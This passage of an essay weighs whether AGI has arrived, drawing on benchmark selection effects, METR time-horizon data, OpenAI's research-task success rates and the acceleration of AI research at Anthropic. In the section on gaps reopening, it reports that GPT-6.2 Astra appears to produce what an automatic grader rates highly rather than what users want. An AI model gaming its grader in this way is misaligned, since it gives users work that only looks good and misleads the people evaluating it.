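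Humans and machines can also fail equally often but in different ways. A driver who fails to stop for a school bus may be in a hurry or looking at her phone, and her lapse affects one car, whereas a flaw in Waymo's software can affect every car that runs it. Some of the software's failures are also ones a person would rarely make. Most drivers know to treat a dark traffic signal as a stop sign, but *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that when San Francisco lost power in December 2025, the robotaxis froze and blocked other cars because they failed to handle the lack of traffic lights.

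Saying that people "fail in a comparable way" can therefore mean that they fail as often or that they make the same kinds of mistake. An insurer should care mostly about frequency and severity. The kind of mistake matters more to a school that has to warn its bus drivers, because it can't guess from experience with people what a robotaxi will get wrong next.

Chen and colleagues' reply that people hallucinate too runs into the same ambiguity. Elisa Freschi, another philosopher commenting on Daily Nous, objects that models' mistakes can be completely unlike human ones. A second commenter adds that a professor could say roughly where her knowledge is thin and would probably make her errors there, whereas a model's errors are completely unpredictable. "Completely unpredictable" is an exaggeration, since recent agents' confidence matches their results better than it used to. But Chen and colleagues'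 reply addresses only whether people make confident mistakes, and a user also needs to know which answers to check.

Even a human comparison that favours the AI system depends on when the comparison starts. In January 2026 a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near her school in Santa Monica. According to Waymo, its taxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and a fully attentive person would have hit her at about 14 mph. She had minor injuries. The 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's model of how quickly a person would react once the child appeared. A careful driver might have slowed down before then, on seeing children and a crossing guard. NHTSA is examining how the cars behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times.

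The school-bus evidence counts against a claim that Waymo's cars can handle everything an ordinary driver meets, because stopped school buses are an ordinary part of weekday driving in Austin. It doesn't refute the claim that the cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Most of us would still say the cars can drive, so in practice we don't treat an ability as all-or-nothing.

### Disagreements of fact and of definition

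The two sides in Nature agree on more than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues accept that models make mistakes, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that models have produced correct proofs. Much of what remains is a choice of definition:

| Question | Chen and colleagues | Quattrociocchi and colleagues | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do models cope with new problems? | Yes, they do more than recombine training data | Not reliably | Tests on new problems |
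| Are their confident errors like people's? | Similar enough | No, people hold back when evidence is thin | The same questions for both |
| How reliable must general intelligence be? | As reliable as an individual person | Resistant to systematic failure | A choice of definition |
| Must it pursue goals of its own? | No | Yes | A choice of definition |
| Does the process matter? | Behaviour is enough | Yes | A philosophical argument |

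Neither side can still rely on its factual claims from February 2026, because the models have changed. Experimental results also vary by ability. Leading models now handle reworded arithmetic well but are poor at inferring what is happening in a photograph.

More testing won't settle the rest. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the commentary to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. Someone who rejects functionalism would reject the conclusion even if models matched people on every test in the table. Such critics would be clearer if they said so instead of citing miscounted mugs, since a model that counted the mugs correctly wouldn't change their minds.

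### Moving goalposts and weakening definitions

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse critics of moving the goalposts. Chen and colleagues complain that industry leaders ask for perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, none of which we demand of individual people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the opposite accusation, that others have weakened the definition of AGI until current models satisfy it. Musser finds some truth in both accusations. For decades, researchers redefined the boundary after each advance to keep machines on the far side of it, and now AI companies are trying to erase it.

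A critic moves the goalposts by accepting a criterion before a system meets it and rejecting it afterwards. Dates are the best evidence of whether this has happened, because a critic who always thought the criterion inadequate has not changed position. Philosophers who reject the Turing test because of Block's machine are therefore not moving the goalposts, since Block published his objection more than forty years before GPT-4.5 fooled its judges.

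Critics who ask for physical skills have precedents as well. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, predicted machines that could read Shakespeare, tell a joke and grease a car, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. A later test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. By these standards, Chen and colleagues have made the target easier. They would answer that greasing a car isn't a cognitive task. The philosopher Daniel Story, also on Daily Nous, finds this awkward because they define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it anthropocentric bias to count human abilities that involve a body.

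The charge that the definition has been weakened depends on what the original required, and the history is less clear than Quattrociocchi and colleagues suggest. They cite Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition as having robustness at its core, but its formula uses an agent's expected reward, which is an average. An agent that earns half the maximum reward every time scores the same as one that earns all of it on half its attempts and nothing on the rest. The formula rewards breadth, as they say, but it doesn't require the dependability they want.

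An argument can also switch terms partway through. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the commentary, points out that the commentary begins with general intelligence and slips into AGI. A reader might accept that a model has some general intelligence, as a child does, but not that it has what investors and governments expect when somebody announces AGI.

### "AGI has arrived"

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived." Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke of "the AGI era" and said that people may look back on this period as when AGI was created. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he added. A week after the release, AGI Society pointed out that neither had given a definition or a test.

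Its assessment compares the model with a long list of proposed tests and stresses that no test is generally accepted. Some results are very high, such as 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Others are much lower, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Nobody had evaluated GPT-6 Astra directly on several of the other proposed dimensions. For two of the oldest tests, including Turing's, the assessment cites only results from earlier GPT models because no others were available.

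The low scores don't refute Huang by themselves. When a model completes 41.4% of a set of automation tasks, we need a human score on the same tasks to tell whether an ordinary person would do better. High scores are also limited as evidence. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that benchmark gains aren't evidence that a system meets the requirements of general intelligence, because the available benchmarks don't cover all those requirements. ARC Prize declined to call the model AGI for a similar reason.

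Huang and Brockman didn't say what they meant, so we have to test the argument on other people's written definitions. Chen and colleagues thought that the models of early 2026 already had general intelligence. By their standard, GPT-6 Astra very probably has it too, even with a few strange failures, which the standard allows.

The result is different if AGI means matching the versatility of a well-educated adult, as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. Working out from a photograph what people are doing and why is among the most ordinary human abilities. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, GPT-6 Astra scored about 40 points lower than people, and it was still far behind when it could look at the pictures repeatedly. The small human sample and the choice of questions are unlikely to explain so large a gap. All four premises are well supported here, so the claim that AGI has arrived with GPT-6 Astra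 fails on this definition.

Gary Marcus answered Huang with criteria he had set in advance. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had listed ten very different tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. People can dispute the choice of tasks, but Marcus can't easily change them without being noticed. Huang and Brockman have made no comparable commitment, so their statements are hard to refute and a buyer learns very little from them.

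AGI Society also raises the problem of what counts as "the system". Within days of these statements, OpenAI announced its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. An internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra produced the proof, and GPT-6 Astra only helped to formalise and check it. A company that pools the best results of several models can describe a system that nobody can use. Critics also need to keep models separate, since Gemini's error in counting a mug is not evidence against GPT-6 Astra.

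## What the gaps say about progress towards general intelligence

A model that falls short of a given definition of AGI this year might meet it next year. People who agree about today's failures disagree about whether those failures will go away, mostly because they disagree about what causes them.

### One cause, many causes, or a shortcut

Some researchers think the gaps share a deep cause that current methods don't remove. Ilya Sutskever said on a podcast in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it, while a second student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and has the better career. Like the first student, models gain their skill through enormous practice, and it doesn't transfer far beyond what they practised.

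Gary Marcus has held a similar view for much longer. R&D World reports that he considers the problem structural and that he described in 1998 how such systems struggle with kinds of things they weren't trained on. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, argues that language models won't reach human-level intelligence because predicting text doesn't teach them how the physical world works. The three disagree about how to fix the problem. Marcus wants systems built from different parts for different jobs, while LeCun wants models that learn to predict the world itself. Sutskever runs a company that is trying to build superintelligence, so he evidently doesn't think the weakness is permanent.

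On a rival view, the gaps are separate problems that developers can fix with more data, more training and better harnesses. A model may miscount mugs because of how its developer added vision, and play an unfamiliar game badly because the harness deletes its reasoning. Greg Brockman is close to this view. In the same R&D World article, he says he is "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI has arrived. He expects it within a couple of years, still jagged but with even its weakest abilities good enough for almost any intellectual task on a computer.

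Another view is that a jagged system can speed up AI research before its gaps close. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains how this could compound through recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI helps to develop better AI. If a model takes over much of the coding and experimenting at an AI company, the next model arrives sooner, does more of the work, and brings forward the one after that. This could happen whether the gaps have one cause or many.

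### What each view predicts

| | One deep cause | Separate gaps | Research speeds up first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scores on new tests of ordinary tasks | Stay low when the tasks are unfamiliar | Rise with each generation of models | May stay low outside research |
| Effect of closing one gap on the next | Small until somebody changes how models learn | Small after a narrow fix, larger after broad training | Has to carry over only between research tasks |
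| Reliability | Improves on practised tasks and lags on new ones | Improves on most tasks | Most important where nobody can check the work |

Checking whether training on one gap also narrows the others is a weaker test than it seems of whether the gaps share a deep cause. If the others don't narrow, the gaps may be separate, or the training may have treated only a symptom of a shared cause. Performance on tasks that nobody has trained for is a better test. If developers are working through a finite list of separate problems, a randomly chosen new task should become less and less likely to reveal one.

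### Why a new test so often starts with a gap

Suppose a team drafts 1,000 questions that people find easy. An old model fails 200 of them and a newer one fails 20. If the team builds a separate test for each model using only the questions that model fails, both models would score 0% when their tests launch, even though the failure rate has fallen by 90%.

The team discarded 80% of its draft questions the first time and 98% the second. Benchmark developers should publish how many drafts they rejected because models solved them, since that number is better evidence about the trend than the score on the remaining questions.

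Humanity's Last Exam was bound to start with low scores because it left out every question that leading models could answer. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best systems rose from about 5% at the beginning of 2025 to about 25% by October. That rise is more informative than the initial 5%, which follows from how the questions were chosen.

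Designers can also select a whole kind of task instead of individual questions. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning on the fly because ARC Prize thought AI was bad at it. In July 2026 Alberto asked whether ARC-AGI-4, then in preparation, would send scores back to a fraction of a percent, and whether anyone can speak of AGI while it is still possible to design such a test. A low starting score would show that AI still has a weakness of this kind. To judge whether such weaknesses are becoming rarer, we would need to know how many test ideas the designers had to abandon.

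### How far a launch score should move belief

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much less a selected test should persuade anybody. Take two hypotheses. If the gaps are *persistent*, models fail at a large share of ordinary tasks that nobody has trained them on, and will go on doing so. If the gaps are *closing*, such failures are becoming rare. Somebody who starts with a 50% belief in each should update as follows:

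belief in persistent gaps = chance of the result if persistent ÷ (chance if persistent + chance if closing)

The chances in this table are invented, but the contrast between the rows doesn't depend on their exact values.

| Result at launch | Chance if gaps are persistent | Chance if gaps are closing | New belief in persistent gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score, tasks chosen because models fail them | 98% | 90% | 52% |
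| Low score, tasks drawn at random from people's work | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| High score, tasks drawn at random from people's work | 40% | 90% | 31% |

A low score on the random sample changes belief by 36 points, but a low score on the selected test changes it by only 2, because testers can find enough failures to fill a benchmark whichever hypothesis is true.

Adding more selected tests doesn't help much either. Ten results like the one in the top row would raise the belief to 70% if they were independent, but they aren't. If gaps are closing and testers can still find enough failures for one benchmark, they can probably find enough for nine more.

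A selected test becomes more useful after its launch, when newer models take it. Suppose a score then rises sharply within six months. We might give this a 60% chance if gaps are closing and a 30% chance if they are persistent, since a company might have trained its model on similar tasks. Our belief in persistent gaps would then fall from 52% to 35%. If we were sure that no company had done this, we might lower the 30% to 10%, and our belief would fall to 15% instead. So a large part of the dispute over what a rising score means is about what was in the training data.

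### Statements made before the results

In April 2026 Semafor reported François Chollet's view that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would represent real progress towards AGI. The best models then scored below 1%. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the same harness. That improvement was rapid, so it counts as real progress by the standard Chollet set in advance. Anyone who accepted his standard in April and now dismisses the result needs a reason that would have been equally valid in April. The possibility that models practised on similar games is one such reason, because ARC Prize had warned about it from the start.

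In July, Alberto extended the line on the chart and expected the benchmark to be saturated by the end of the year. It was saturated in September with the Provider Adapter, but not yet with the Standard harness. He also thought that reaching 50% now depended on the harness, which he called "scaffolding", rather than on a more intelligent model. He was half right, since the Provider Adapter helped enormously, but GPT-6 Astra also passed 50% without it.

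Marcus's record is mixed too. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, a critique from spring 2025, he ridicules a prediction then circulating on social media that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most messy intellectual tasks longer than an hour. He was probably right. In March 2026 OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks, even though that work is done on computers, where models are strong.

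His broader claim, that the gains from scale had begun to fade, is harder to judge. Bengio and colleagues attribute the advances of 2025 to new training for reasoning and say they came largely without bigger training runs. So Marcus may have been right that building ever larger models was bringing smaller gains, but anybody who took this to mean that progress would stall was wrong. R&D World also credits him with predicting that GPT-5 would be underwhelming. Many users were underwhelmed when it came out, although by the measure in the next part it was well ahead of the previous year's models.

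### Measuring ability in hours

The most cited evidence on trends comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

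The 50% horizon has grown at an extraordinary rate. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives all but the last of these figures, which comes from fasterplease, in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*:

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
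| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | about 16 hours |

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success threshold. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Putting both numbers into the formula gives a b of about 0.58, so the model should complete about 71% of one-hour tasks. If the curve holds for very short tasks, which it may well not, the model would reach 95% success only on tasks of about two minutes or less.

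The newest figures are also very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving too few it couldn't solve for METR to find its limit. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

This makes forecasts about the horizon hard to check. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. After the result for Opus 4.6, she judged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that she had been much too conservative. She may be right, but the interval for that one model already contained her whole range. A LessWrong post from the same period, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold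 before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, so the forecast can't be fully judged for another year.

### The same question on real work

Even a precise horizon would cover a narrow range of work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists ways in which METR has acknowledged that its tasks differ from real jobs. A computer can score every task, which excludes much work that calls for judgement. None of the tasks involves working with or against other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalise mistakes. An entry in METR's *Notes*, an index of its shorter studies, reports that software maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' code that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark.

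OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents complete, without help, the tasks that its researchers actually give them. These tasks come closer to an unselected sample, because they weren't picked for being ones that models fail. The success rates are OpenAI's. The last two columns come from drawing a curve like METR's through each pair of rates, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale.

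| | Tasks of 2–4 hours | Tasks of 4–8 hours | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The success rate on hours-long tasks at least doubled in seven months, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models barely improve outside benchmarks. The length of task they complete dependably seems to have grown much less. But the last column extrapolates to tasks far shorter than those measured, and small errors in the success rates change the result a lot. If the October rate for two-to-four-hour tasks were 48%, for example, the 80% length would be 26 minutes.

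Naam reaches a similar result with fuller data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts the 80% length at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and broken tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extending METR's trend with a general capability index would suggest 33 and 41 times those lengths, respectively. Naam adds that the gap has been growing, since OpenAI's 80% length rose far more slowly between June and October than such extensions predict.

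Part of the difference comes from how the two organisations measure task length. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may finish the same task up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's researchers estimate how long a task would take them personally, an hour at OpenAI may be equivalent to many hours at METR. That could account for much of a 33-fold difference but not for its growth. The difference may have grown because people hand over harder tasks as agents improve. OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks may have changed, which would make its agents' progress look slower than it was.

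In the same data, success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

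### METR's update of November 2026

METR had meanwhile been working on the limits of its own tasks. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which reports new evaluations of publicly available models on abilities relevant to AI research. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, says the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. In one judgement task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then marked. In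 another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The results for designing evaluations are hard to reconcile. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar may be lower than usefulness. If the ratings are sound, models are improving on judgement too, from a lower starting point. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish, because no program can mark the answers and people may disagree about them.

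The way models are trained could explain this pattern simply. Developers can run reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, on millions of problems when a computer can check each answer. This is harder to do for choosing a research direction, because nobody knows for months whether the choice was good. Sutskever and Brockman could both accept this explanation, but they would disagree about whether skill gained on checkable problems will eventually carry over to problems that are hard to check.

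### Does closing one gap help with the next?

The experiments described earlier suggest that the range of weaknesses training fixes depends largely on how varied the training is. Training KataGo on one kind of ring left it vulnerable to others, whereas CLIP's varied training images helped it with several kinds of unfamiliar image. None of these studies found that fixing one weakness also fixed a very different one.

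shash42 describes the same pattern for language models. If developers can describe a kind of task, they can now create data for it and raise the score, and models also cope with many combinations of things they have seen. But everyone wants something slightly different, and each success leads people to try the model on new problems, which exposes new weaknesses. On this account a user may notice a constant supply of failures even though the range of things the model can do keeps growing. The remedy shash42 proposes is to test how quickly models adapt through interaction, which is also what ARC-AGI-3 tries to measure.

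Gaps that have closed may also reopen. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi wrote in late November that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but finds it extremely hard to work out what the user wanted, a weakness thezvi had thought was already fixed. The evidence is users' impressions, which were mostly negative, and Sam Altman's admission that OpenAI had more to do to make the new models pleasant to work with. Training may be the cause, since the model seems very good at producing what an automatic grader would rate highly. If so, training improved some abilities but damaged another, and counting only the gaps that closed would overstate progress.

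This evidence does not settle whether the failures share one deep cause, but it gives reason to doubt that fixing the famous ones will fix the rest. The steep rise in performance on OpenAI's ordinary research tasks is evidence that developers are doing more than patching benchmarks.

### Faster research with the gaps still open

In autumn 2026 METR examined whether AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate is also very uncertain, and rules out faster growth in computing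 as the cause.

The acceleration in AI research surprised people who follow the subject closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Researchers at Anthropic mostly used the models as assistants, so the acceleration came from systems that still needed people for much of the work. This is consistent with jagged systems being able to speed up research.

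Outsiders can't check the central numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also warns that its measure may exaggerate the real improvement because it relies on tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

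Smaller experiments have had mixed results. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers tried to make a training script run faster with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task, and because it compared two models, it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

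Agents working alone did much worse on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run trying to improve an already highly tuned record. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% improvement, so $10,000 of human effort should buy about 4% if the cost of each 1% stays constant.

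The remaining gaps limit how far such a speed-up can go. Suppose agents do 70% of the work in a research project ten times as fast as people, and the other 30% takes as long as before. The project then takes 0.30 + 0.07 = 0.37 of the original time, so it is 2.7 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would make it only 3.3 times as fast. For research to keep accelerating, that 30% has to shrink too. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident.

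Deciding what to try appears to be one of the slow parts of research at OpenAI. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of OpenAI's figures, says that staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some who worked on the initial training had developed ideas with an agent. One of them claimed to judge better than the models which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure that this would stay true for long.
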